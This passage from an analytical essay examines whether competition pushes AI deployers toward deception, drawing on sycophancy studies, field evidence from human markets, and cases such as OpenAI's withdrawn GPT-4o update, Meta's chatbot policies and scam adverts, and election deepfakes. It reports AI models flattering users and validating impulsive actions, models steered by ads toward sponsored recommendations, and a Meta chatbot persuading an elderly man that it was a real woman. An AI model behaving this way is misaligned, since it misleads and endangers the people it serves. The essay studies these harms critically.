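Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is the best-documented way for an AI to win approval without being truthful. It became a public issue in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o for being too flattering. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI that either affirmed what they had done or didn't. The flattered participants felt more in the right and were less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the AI's responses about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

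Because the researchers assigned the two AIs at random, the result shows that flattery itself raised approval. In the version of the study published in *Science* in March 2026, which had three experiments and 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues also reported that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. It is harder to say whether such affirmation is false, because the standard for being in the wrong was often a vote among Reddit readers, who had heard only one side of the story.

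User ratings don't necessarily teach a model to flatter. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three large collections of human choices between replies, which developers use in training. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. Where the choices do favour flattery, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses a mathematical analysis to trace the problem to the choices rather than to a fault in the training method, so a better method would reproduce the bias more accurately.

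If developers couldn't resist competitive pressure toward flattery, newer models should flatter more. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no substantial trend in that direction on its measures of agreement and flattery. Developers have also worked to reduce flattery, so the flat trend shows only that they have been able to resist the pressure, not that it is absent.

Raters don't always favour the AI that misleads them. In the first two conspiracy experiments, people gave higher ratings for argument quality to the AI that argued for their theory. But when Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments and excluded conversations in which the model disobeyed its instructions, the AI that argued against the theory got higher overall ratings.

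Real users' ratings of Anthropic's Claude also show both reactions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations in which the AI appeared to have distorted a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual when the distortion affected their beliefs about reality, and much less often when it affected their value judgements or actions. A plausible reason is that users can mistake a false belief for an insight but notice the consequences of a bad decision. The ratings cover whole conversations, though, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more honest reply.

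## How competition affects honesty in human markets

Almost none of the experiments on AI varied how much competition a seller faced. Economists have studied this in people by having some participants compete and others not, and by comparing firms with many rivals to firms with few. On average, competition makes people behave slightly worse, but in real markets, whether it increases or reduces dishonesty seems to depend on whether the customer gains or loses from the dishonesty.

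### Laboratory experiments

The broadest test is *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), organised by Huber, Dreber and colleagues, in which 45 research teams each designed an experiment to test whether competition affects moral behaviour. The organisers ran all the designs online at once and randomly assigned 18,123 people to them, about 400 per design. In each design, only some participants competed. The teams registered their analyses in advance and the organisers reported every result, so selective publication can't have skewed the average.

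In one design, participants solved puzzles for five minutes and reported their own scores, earning 10p for each puzzle they claimed to have solved. Those in the competitive group earned another 70p if they reported more than a randomly chosen opponent. In another, participants positioned sliders on a screen and then decided how much of 50p to give to charity. In the competitive group, the best of 25 at the slider task won £10.

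Competition worsened behaviour by an average of 0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). At that average, a randomly chosen person who faced competition would behave better than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 48% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

The differences between designs were larger than the average effect. Seven designs gave at least suggestive evidence that competition made behaviour worse, two gave such evidence that it made behaviour better, and 36 were inconclusive. Huber and colleagues calculate that a single experiment drawn from this set could plausibly find anything from a harm of 0.48 standard deviations to a benefit of 0.31. Any one laboratory result on this question therefore deserves little weight, even if many people took part.

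They also looked for features that might explain the differences. In 26 of the designs, behaving badly could help a participant win, as the race-to-the-bottom argument describes. The effect in those designs wasn't clearly larger than in the other 19, though the comparison had little statistical power. One team found that only the losers of its number-guessing game became more dishonest afterwards, by 0.34 standard deviations. The Conversation (2023) describes this as an exploratory result that nobody had yet replicated.

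Designs like these have no customers who can switch to a competitor, so they test whether competing changes what people are willing to do, but not whether a market rewards them for it.

In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) had participants choose between receiving money and saving the life of a mouse. Some decided alone, some bargained in pairs, and some traded in a larger market. According to the summary in Improbable Research's *Experimentally kill a mouse in/for/because of the market* (2013), people who bargained in pairs or traded in the larger market were substantially more willing to let the mouse die than those who decided alone, and the price of a mouse's life fell steeply in the larger market.

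In this experiment, the willingness to kill had already risen in the two-person market, where neither side had a rival, though people often cite the experiment as evidence that competition corrupts. Falk and Szech, quoted by Irlenbusch and Saxler, suggest three reasons, none of which requires competitors: traders can share the guilt, they learn what other people consider normal, and a market focuses attention on money.

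The falling price isn't good evidence of corruption either. Buyers deal with whoever asks least, so a market with many sellers will have a low price even if nobody's values have changed. Traders also had repeated chances to make a deal, whereas people deciding alone chose once. *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* (Breyer and Weimann, 2013) even argues that the results support the opposite conclusion.

*Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015) reports a more reassuring result from another laboratory market. Sellers could make a product cheaply, which harmed a third person, or spend more to reduce the harm. Many Swiss participants kept choosing the more responsible product, and buyers paid extra for it. An earlier version (Bartling and Weber, 2013) reports that this behaviour generally persisted when sellers faced more competition and when buyers had limited information.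 The replication database FORRT lists one successful replication, though Bartling also led that study.

This counts against the idea that competition inevitably makes sellers less scrupulous. But the responsible sellers had customers who were willing to pay for responsibility. An AI deployer that stops making a false claim can expect the same support only if its customers know the claim was false.

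### When the customer wants the false answer

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet pollution standards. The driver wants a pass, and the garage wants the driver to come back for repairs, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year. The state fixes the price of the test, so garages can't compete by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010 and compared garages with more rivals within 0.2 miles to those with fewer.

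Each additional rival was associated with a rise of 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points in the share of cars that passed. Since 93% of cars passed, this amounts to about one extra pass for every hundred cars that should have failed. The first rival seems to have had about three times that effect. Bennett and colleagues estimate that there would have been at least 39,000 more failed tests over the four years if no garage had had a nearby rival, which is about 2% of the failures in their data.

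The main threat to this inference is that garages don't choose their locations at random. Places with many garages might also have better-maintained cars, or neighbouring mechanics might teach one another how to cheat. The researchers controlled for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood, and then made three further comparisons:

- **Garages with no customers to lose.** Some organisations, such as utilities and police departments, run garages that test only their own vehicles. Pass rates at these garages didn't rise with the number of garages nearby.
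- **Cars that are hard to cheat on.** A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets the car's self-checks. The rules let cars built before 2001 pass with two self-checks incomplete, and newer cars with only one. Each rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.
- **Drivers who rarely switch.** Owners of luxury cars were less likely to change garages when there were others nearby, and competition didn't raise their pass rate.

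Bennett and colleagues still say they can't definitively call the effect causal. That is fair, but an alternative explanation would have to account for all three patterns, and it is hard to think of one that does.

This is the best field evidence for premise 5, that a deployer who abstains loses ground. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. New garages, which had few regular customers, responded to each rival several times as strongly as established ones, even though new garages with no rival nearby were stricter than average. The pattern persisted despite state enforcement, which in 2010 included nearly 7,000 audits, 66 licence revocations and 109 suspensions.

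Even so, nearby rivals may account for only a small part of the cheating. Earlier research on an older type of emissions test, cited by Bennett and colleagues, estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. One car in a hundred per rival is small by comparison. The comparison is rough, because the older test was easier to manipulate and a garage with no rival within 0.2 miles may well have one a mile away. But a garage, like a monopolist selling watch cases, has a reason to please its customers however many competitors it has.

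Credit ratings work similarly. A company that issues bonds pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them, and wants a high rating. Investors use the rating for free and need it to be accurate. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated this business, until a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of bond ratings in the typical industry from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

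*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used differences in Fitch's growth across industries to study how the two older agencies responded. When Fitch's share of an industry was 14 percentage points higher, the older agencies' ratings were higher by the equivalent of about one firm in five being rated one step higher, such as A instead of A−. With controls for each firm's finances and fixed characteristics, the increase was equivalent to one firm in nine.

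The ratings also became less informative. In one analysis, firms with a risky rating were 7.7 times as likely as firms with a safe one to default within three years where Fitch had a small market share, but only 2.2 times as likely where its share was large. Becker and Milbourn suggest, following Klein and Leffler, that the older agencies had less future profit to protect and so less reason to guard their reputations.

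The Fitch result has a weakness, because Fitch may have gained market share in industries that were changing for other reasons. Becker and Milbourn found no link between its growth and an industry's borrowing or profits. Company accounts predicted defaults at least as well where Fitch was strong, so these industries don't seem to have been harder to judge. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings. A later study of firms in many countries, which HKUST (2023) summarises, found that global agencies inflated their ratings more after losing market power. The evidence leans towards competition inflating ratings, but the Fitch result is not settled.

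Liver transplants are a purer example of a race to the bottom. Jason Snyder, one of Bennett's co-authors, found in 2010 that competition led American transplant centres to exaggerate how ill their patients were. Bennett and colleagues write that centres admitted patients to intensive care unnecessarily to move them up the waiting list. Because rival centres did the same, patients' health was about the same as it would have been if every centre had been honest.

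### When the customer is the one deceived

Ski resorts report each morning how much new snow fell, and skiers use the reports to decide where to go. An inflated report harms the resort's own paying customers. Zinman and Zitzewitz (2016), in *Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?*, compared these reports with government data for the four winters from 2004 to 2008. The resorts reported 12% to 23% more snow than the government data showed.

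A resort might stand in an unusually snowy spot, so the researchers also compared each resort's weekend and weekday reports. More skiers are free to choose a resort at weekends, but snow doesn't fall more heavily then. Resorts reported about 0.24 inches more snow on weekend mornings, or roughly 0.18 inches more after adjusting for government snowfall estimates. Most resorts seem to have been honest or nearly so, while perhaps 10% to 15% exaggerated by half an inch or more.

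Zinman and Zitzewitz call their evidence on competition inconclusive. Their text describes more weekend exaggeration at resorts with more competitors, but the estimate they report appears to show the opposite, and it doesn't hold when they use a different measure of snowfall. So the study shows that firms exaggerate more when exaggeration is more profitable, but not that competition causes it.

The paper has more evidence on how customers' ability to check claims affects honesty. In January 2009 the website Skireport.com added a feature to its iPhone app that let skiers post their own reports, and the resorts' weekend exaggeration disappeared. In a 2012 version of the paper, Zinman and Zitzewitz report that the exaggeration fell more at resorts where iPhones had good reception. By 2016 they called this result "merely suggestive", since other technology, such as webcams on the slopes, could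 have had the same effect.

The 2012 version also includes data on visits to the resorts' websites. On weekdays, visits rose when a resort reported more snow. At weekends they did not, which suggests that skiers had learned to discount weekend reports. Exaggeration therefore probably won the resorts few customers, yet some of them kept doing it, so firms' persistence with a deception does not show that it works. An honest resort would also have struggled to convince skiers of a real Saturday snowfall, much as the makers of good watch cases lose out when buyers stop trusting sellers' descriptions.

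Weekend exaggeration was also about 0.15 inches smaller at resorts that gave dissatisfied skiers their money back. A refund works much like a warrant, although honest resorts may simply have been more willing to offer refunds.

Competition can improve quality when customers notice it for themselves. In "Competition and Product Quality in the Supermarket Industry" (2011), David Matsa used data collected for the US consumer price index to track how often shops ran out of products. Stores facing stronger competition ran out less often, and competition from Walmart reduced shortages at large chains by about a third. Walmart chose where to open, so those areas could have differed in other ways. But the result makes sense, because a shopper sees an empty shelf at once and can go to another shop the same day.

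Evidence that competition directly improves honesty is harder to find than evidence that it keeps shelves full. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?*, a summary of a study on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, concludes that competition effectively deters corporate misconduct. It reports that firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Corporate misconduct covers more than deceiving customers, so the finding is only indirect support for the idea that competition keeps sellers truthful.

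### Who gains from the falsehood

Competition makes firms work harder to please customers who can take their business elsewhere. Whether this makes firms more honest depends on what those customers want and what they can see.

| Market | Paying customer | Who bears the cost of poor or false information | Can they check? | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | Driver, who gains from a false pass | People who breathe the air | Hardly ever | More false passes |
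| Credit ratings | Bond issuer, who gains from a high rating | Investors | Only years later, if the firm defaults | Probably higher ratings, but disputed |
| Snow reports | Skier, who loses | The same skier | On arrival, and earlier once other skiers post reports | Unclear |
| Supermarket stock | Shopper, who loses from empty shelves | The same shopper | Immediately | Fewer shortages |

These are only a few markets, and they differ in other ways. For instance, garages can't change their prices, while supermarkets can. The pattern is still a better guide than the laboratory average because it explains why results from real markets conflict.

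This distinction also separates AI deployers that look alike. A shop that writes its own pitches is like the ski resort, because the buyer of a watch case loses if the claim about silicone is made up, and may find out. A company that sells pitch-writing software to shops is closer to the garage, because its customer is the shop, which gains from the made-up claim, at least until returns and bad reviews arrive. If such companies compete on how much their software raises sales, the one whose software makes up the most could win the most shops. To prevent this, shops would have to demand accuracy, and they have little reason to do so for credence claims.

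Flattering chatbots fall in between. The user enjoys the flattery and may come back for it, as a driver returns to a lenient garage, but she also suffers some of the harm if she acts on bad advice. Voters who like hearing false attacks on the other side are in a similar position, except that most of the harm falls on everyone else.

### Differences between human sellers and AI

Cheating takes people effort. A mechanic has to clear the fault codes on each car, whereas a tuned model can add a false detail to a thousand pitches as easily as to one. In New York, competition affected the cars that were easy to cheat on and hardly affected the others. If that holds more generally, easier deception would make sellers respond more strongly to rivals, so the modest effects in human markets could understate the effects with AI.

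Competition made the garages more lenient towards ordinary drivers but not towards luxury-car owners, who were less likely to switch garages. Software could adjust its treatment of each customer in the same way, and the experiments on training with user feedback suggest that a model can learn to do this without being told to.

Speed could help sellers exaggerate or help customers catch them. A seller that retunes its model on each week's sales can find a profitable exaggeration faster than a marketing department can. But customers can also check claims faster. The skiers' app let them compare their experiences, and the exaggeration disappeared soon afterward. Such comparisons would be harder if a chatbot told each shopper something different.

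Another difference is that a human employee may refuse to lie, though this safeguard is probably weaker than it sounds, at least for small frauds. New York's inspectors earned hourly wages, so they had little to gain from passing a dirty car. Yet earlier research cited by Bennett and colleagues found that inspectors who changed jobs adjusted to the pass rate of their new garage. The employer's practice seems to have mattered more than the inspector's conscience. Employees may resist more when the harm is obvious, and they can report their employer to a regulator.

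AI models sometimes refuse too, as GPT-5.2 mostly did when researchers asked it to promote conspiracy theories. A developer can build refusals into every copy of a model at once, while each garage has to rely on its own staff. But a deployer that dislikes a model's refusals can switch to another model or tune a downloadable one, which is easier than finding and training a more compliant workforce. None of these field studies compared human staff with AI, so we can only guess how much protection is lost when software replaces a reluctant employee.

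The laboratory findings carry over least to AI. Guilt, resentment at losing and ideas about what is normal may affect the managers who decide how to tune a model and whether to check its output. But tuning a model on sales can spread false claims even when nobody involved has such motives.

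## What companies, candidates and influencers have done with AI

The evidence on deployed systems consists of individual cases. Even a long list of scandals can't establish how often deployers deceive, because reporters and regulators look for misconduct, and a shop whose model describes its goods accurately makes no news. But the cases involve the managers who decide what to optimise, whom the experiments left out. In a few cases, leaked documents and interviews with staff show what a company measured, what it knew and what made it stop.

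### Chatbots that please their users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it three days later. When one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the plan had potential. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

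OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals at once, some of which reflect whether an answer is correct or safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a reply's total score is

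(1 − *w*)*P* + *wT*,

where *P* is the score from the main signal, *T* is the score from users' thumbs, and *w* is the weight on the thumbs. A candid reply scores 0.80 on *P* and 0.60 on *T*, and a flattering one scores 0.70 and 0.85. When *w* is 0.2, the candid reply wins by 0.76 to 0.73. When *w* is 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 0.76 to 0.72. Two changes that each add 0.2 to the weight would both pass a separate test, and together they would train the model to flatter.

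OpenAI then tried the model on a small share of users, who liked it. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery that could block a release. It released the model because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that by April 2025 the share of people who returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure. Users preferred a version known internally as HH to the other candidates and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. So OpenAI did not intend for training to produce the flattery,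 but it chose to release the model despite that team's warning.

Users rejected the update within days, faster than any regulator could have acted, but they objected only to flattery they noticed. OpenAI went back to its March version. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had complained that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and he seems to have included that version. It remained in use until August, when the less validating GPT-5 replaced it.

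Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so some crises would have coincided with its use anyway, and the count doesn't measure how many it caused. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits.

The April update is good evidence that seeking user approval can by itself make a model less honest. A monopolist hoping to sell subscriptions would also track how many people came back. The role of competition is clearer in October, when the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He wrote that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and an attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose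 a friendlier personality, though some had asked for one because they missed the old model. These events show that managers saw the safer model as a competitive problem, but they don't establish that competition made ChatGPT less truthful.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had a written policy that let its chatbots mislead people. Reuters reported on the internal rulebook in August 2025, in a story that the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints. The rules allowed a chatbot to tell someone that quartz crystals treat advanced colon cancer, because Meta didn't require information to be accurate. They also allowed romantic conversations with children. One Meta chatbot persuaded a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man that it was a real woman and gave him an address to visit. He fell on the way and died of his injuries.

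Two people familiar with the meetings told Reuters that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta removed the passages about children from its chatbot policy after Reuters asked about them, and called them erroneous. It did not change the rule that let chatbots give false information at that time.

### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT for people on its free and cheapest plans. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the company promised to label ads, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence those answers. It also said that it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and that ads would not appear near conversations about health, mental health or politics.

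Competition is a doubtful explanation for OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. PPC Land recounts that in December 2025 Altman issued a "code red" that postponed advertising so that staff could improve ChatGPT. Pressure from rivals therefore delayed the ads at first. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI announced the ads two days after Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. OpenAI was therefore not copying its main rival's chatbot, although Google already showed ads with the AI summaries in its search results. The cost of serving hundreds of millions of free users is reason enough to want advertisers.

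OpenAI's ad sales reached an annual rate of $1 billion in under 200 days, according to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In most campaigns, advertisers now either pay for each click or have the system optimise for an outcome such as a purchase. This creates pressure to optimise which ad a user sees, but not the answer above it.

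OpenAI has loosened some of its advertising rules. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, reported that the company had changed them four times between March and August. Accepting a health company's ad doesn't necessarily break the January promise, which covered which conversations carry ads rather than what advertisers may sell. Still, users would have trouble noticing the change.

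Both ads and operator instructions can change what models recommend. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled drug advert raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) recounts an earlier study in which a mild instruction from the operator led most of 23 leading models to recommend a sponsored flight at about twice the price. In its own experiments, the most effective request that a user could add cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten downloadable models and to zero in two of OpenAI's.

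Those models received the ad or the nudge as part of their input. The separation OpenAI promises could work by never giving ads to the model that writes the answer, so that ads can't affect the answer. But in January OpenAI also looked forward to letting people ask questions about an ad directly, and in August it said it would explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users. Once a user discusses an ad with the chatbot, the ad's text is part of the conversation. A label tells the user that it's an ad, but the drug experiment suggests that labels don't stop ads from influencing a model.

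Outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's promise. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) examined 1,536 responses to shopping questions and found that the recommended products often changed when researchers repeated a request, so a single changed recommendation doesn't show that an ad caused it. Detecting a shift as large as the one in the drug experiment would take roughly 240 answers with the ad and 240 without, and detecting a one-percentage-point shift would take about 36,000 of each. The stakes are higher for ChatGPT than for its rivals because it expressed a personal preference in 79% of the responses that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's search summaries.

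OpenAI says its measures of users' trust have remained strong. But users who can't tell whether an advert influenced an answer would go on trusting it either way, so the impartiality of the advice is a credence claim. No evidence here suggests that OpenAI has broken its promise, and a firm whose paying customers can leave has some reason to keep it. However, the market and the press can't enforce the promise, because they can't test it.

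### Meta's scam adverts and the fines it expected

In November 2025 Reuters began publishing a series of stories based on internal Meta documents about scam adverts on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The documents come close to a direct test of premise 4, because Meta's staff had compared the revenue from the adverts with the penalties they expected.

| Meta's internal estimate | Amount |
|---|---|
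| Revenue in 2024 from adverts for scams and banned goods | About $16 billion, or 10% of the total |
| Yearly revenue from scam adverts with clear signs of fraud | About $7 billion |
| Penalties it expected for scam adverts | Up to $1 billion |
| Cost of verifying every advertiser's identity | About $2 billion |
| Revenue it might lose by blocking unverified advertisers | Up to 4.8% of the total, or $7.9 billion at 2024 levels |
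| Possible cost if Europe and Britain made it liable for users' losses | Up to $9.3 billion |

In the earlier formula, *pF* was at most $1 billion and *G* was roughly $7 billion. The comparison is rough because revenue isn't profit, honest adverts would fill some of the space that banned ones left, and the $1 billion may not have been a yearly figure. But Meta's staff reached the same conclusion in a November 2024 document, which said that revenue from the riskiest scam adverts almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. It added that leadership had decided to act only when regulators were about to.

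Meta disputes much of this. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave a selective view and that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts. Meta declined to give a corrected estimate. Stone also said that it was not company policy to act only when forced to, and that users' reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Meta did plan to cut the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods, to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027.

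Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. Early in 2025 it told the team that vets advertisers not to take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue, though Stone says this was not a hard limit. Meta charged suspected fraudsters below the 95% threshold more to win an advertising auction. This surcharge resembles Pigou's tax, except that the money goes to the company that shows the adverts. Stone said that it reduced scam reports and slightly reduced Meta's revenue.

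In 2022, Meta classed scam adverts as a "low severity" problem but told staff to focus on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because those scams risked upsetting advertisers and public figures. Like New York's emissions garages, Meta attended first to the people whose business it could lose.

Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers suggests it could have done much more to stop scams. Meta calculated that 19% of its 2024 revenue from these advertisers, over $3 billion, came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut that share to 9% in half a year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. According to one document, staff paused the work after a "follow-up from Zuck". Meta spokesman Andy Stone says that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against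 scams worldwide.

A bigger fine changed Meta's conduct. Taiwan threatened $180,000 for each unverified scam advert, and Meta's staff calculated that the total would exceed all its profits there, so it verified its advertisers. A fine that large is a deterrent even if the regulator catches few scams. If an advert brings in $1,000, a 0.6% chance of the fine is enough to outweigh the revenue. Taiwan's government reports that investment scam adverts fell by 96%, though it had also built its own system to scan for them, and in Meta's tests verification produced an immediate drop of at most 29%. Meta also found that its software showed the blocked adverts more often in other countries, which shifted the harm there.

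Japanese regulators judged Meta by searching its public library of adverts for likely scams. Meta's staff worked out which search terms people used, ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent adverts they found. Within months these searches found almost none, a legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not require verification. Stone says this was not misleading, because Meta removed the adverts from its platforms as well as from the library. But deleting the adverts that appear in regulators' searches improves the regulators' measure more than it improves the platform. A company can optimise for a regulator's approval in much the same way that an AI model can optimise for a user's approval.

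Fraudsters created most of these scams deliberately, but Meta's software amplified them without anyone deciding that it should. The system that personalises adverts shows more scams to people who have clicked on one. Jeff Horwitz, the Reuters reporter, placed test adverts asking people whether they wanted to earn 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Meta's AI tool generated ten variants with new pictures and text, including a promise of "a steady weekly income with our proven system", although no such system existed. Horwitz declined the tool's offer to run all the variants and move his money to whichever performed best.

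This is a commercial use of nearly the same procedure as in *Moloch's Bargain*, except that the tool shifts an advertising budget between finished adverts. Reuters did not report whether Meta also trains the model on the winning adverts.

Competition explains little of Meta's tolerance of scam ads. Meta's own reviewers concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta than on Google, which had announced in 2020 that it would verify all its advertisers and had reached more than 90% of them by 2025. Consultants hired by Meta found TikTok stricter too, at least in China. If competition had lowered Meta's standards, its rivals should have been laxer than Meta. Google may even have put pressure on Meta to be stricter, since Meta's staff wrote that Google's approach was changing what the industry and regulators expected. Meta did need money to compete in AI, with up to $72 billion of capital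 spending planned for 2025, but a monopolist would also have wanted to keep the $7 billion in revenue from scam ads.

Court rulings may raise the penalties Meta can expect for scam adverts. In October 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over them. *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, from the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, alleges that Meta helped to create and refine the adverts as well as showing them, which bears on whether the law treats it as a mere host. Horwitz and Paul (2026), in *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*, report that Meta calls the suit unfounded and says it removed more than 159 million scam adverts in the past year. The day before, a New Mexico judge had ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading consumers about privacy. That case concerned different conduct, but an order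 of that size makes an expected penalty of $1 billion look too low.

### Enforcement against deceptive AI claims

American regulators have mostly pursued people who exaggerated what their AI could do. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay the FTC $193,000 in a settlement finalized in early 2025. A few months later, accessiBe settled for $1 million over claims that its software could make any website accessible to disabled people. The FTC also acted against Workado, whose tool for detecting AI-written text was advertised as 98% accurate but scored 53% in testing. Workado paid nothing. These are ordinary cases of false advertising by people, so they provide little evidence about models that learn to deceive.

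The FTC's case against Rytr is closer to the race-to-the-bottom argument. Rytr sold a writing tool that could turn a few words into a detailed customer review, adding specifics the user had never supplied, and some subscribers generated tens of thousands of reviews. Like the company selling pitch-writing software to shops, Rytr had paying customers who gained from the invented details. A 2024 settlement order barred Rytr from offering the feature. In December 2025, the FTC, under new leadership, set the order aside, saying that the complaint had not established a violation and that the order burdened innovation. Sellers who post fake reviews still risk civil penalties.

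Courts have dealt more firmly with businesses whose chatbots mislead customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after its chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling established that the company was responsible, at least in that tribunal, but few customers would sue over C$800. The error also lost Air Canada goodwill and gained it little, so it looks like a malfunction rather than a result of optimisation or competition.

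### Candidates

Campaigns have used AI mainly to make images and voices. In October 2025, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee released a video of an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, saying of a government shutdown that every day gets better for his side. Schumer had said this to a print reporter, but the footage was fabricated. The video carried a small AI label. It used a real quote to give a false impression, much as the AI systems that argued for conspiracy theories often used true claims, and it would have passed a check of its factual claims.

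In the same month, Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York posted an AI-made video of criminals endorsing his opponent, Zohran Mamdani. The campaign deleted it almost at once and blamed a staff mistake, and Cuomo lost the election. Days before Ireland's presidential vote, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly, the front-runner, withdrawing from the race. Meta took it down after complaints, and she won easily. Both winners were already ahead, so neither result measures the effect of the video.

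Electoral rivalry motivated the Schumer and Cuomo videos, but people decided what the videos would show, and AI made them cheap to produce. None of them came from a model that a campaign had tuned on voters' reactions, which is the process the race-to-the-bottom argument describes. For candidates, then, premise 1 has support only in a weaker form. These cases show that campaigns will use AI to mislead, but not that they tune it to win.

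Counts from the 2024 elections suggest such material was rare. Meta said AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 political uses of AI from around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They judged that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Both counts depend on someone recognising the material as AI-made. A fake video makes people suspect AI, but a persuasive paragraph with two invented statistics doesn't, so these figures provide almost no evidence about tuned campaign text. They also predate the better tools of 2025 and 2026.

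Disclosure rules have developed unevenly. Since 2018 Meta has required political advertisers in the United States to supply an identity document and a confirmed address, and it lets users see who paid, according to reporting reprinted by the Pulitzer Prizes. Meta introduced the rule after a public scandal over Russian advertisers who had posed as American activists in 2016, but did not extend it to sellers. Meta and Google also ask political advertisers to disclose AI-altered images and voices. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write a specific rule on AI, and in August 2025 a federal judge ruled against California's attempts to restrict election deepfakes.

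Labels may also hurt candidates who disclose their use of AI. In an experiment by researchers at New York University, viewers thought less of a candidate whose advert carried an AI disclaimer. A campaign that expects this reaction has a reason to leave the label off unless all its opponents must use one. Disclosure is therefore one of the few areas where premise 5 fits campaigns closely.

Regulators have punished at least one flagrant use of AI to deceive voters. In January 2024 the political consultant Steve Kramer arranged calls to New Hampshire voters that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, though a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. Kramer had worked for a rival candidate, whose campaign denied involvement. He said he had meant to warn people about AI.

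The public expected worse than the counts showed. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of a random sample of US adults, 57% were very or extremely concerned that people would use AI to spread false information about the election. The survey is a sound measure of how worried people were, but it doesn't measure how much of this false information they saw. Surveys of marketers and campaign consultants could show how many tune their models, but software vendors and trade groups commission many of these surveys and poll whoever volunteers.

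Scammers also use deepfakes of politicians. Which? (2025) cites research that found scammers had spent more than £21,000 in one month on over 250 Meta adverts (about £84 each) for an investment fraud that used deepfakes of Keir Starmer, the British prime minister.

### Influencers and paid posts

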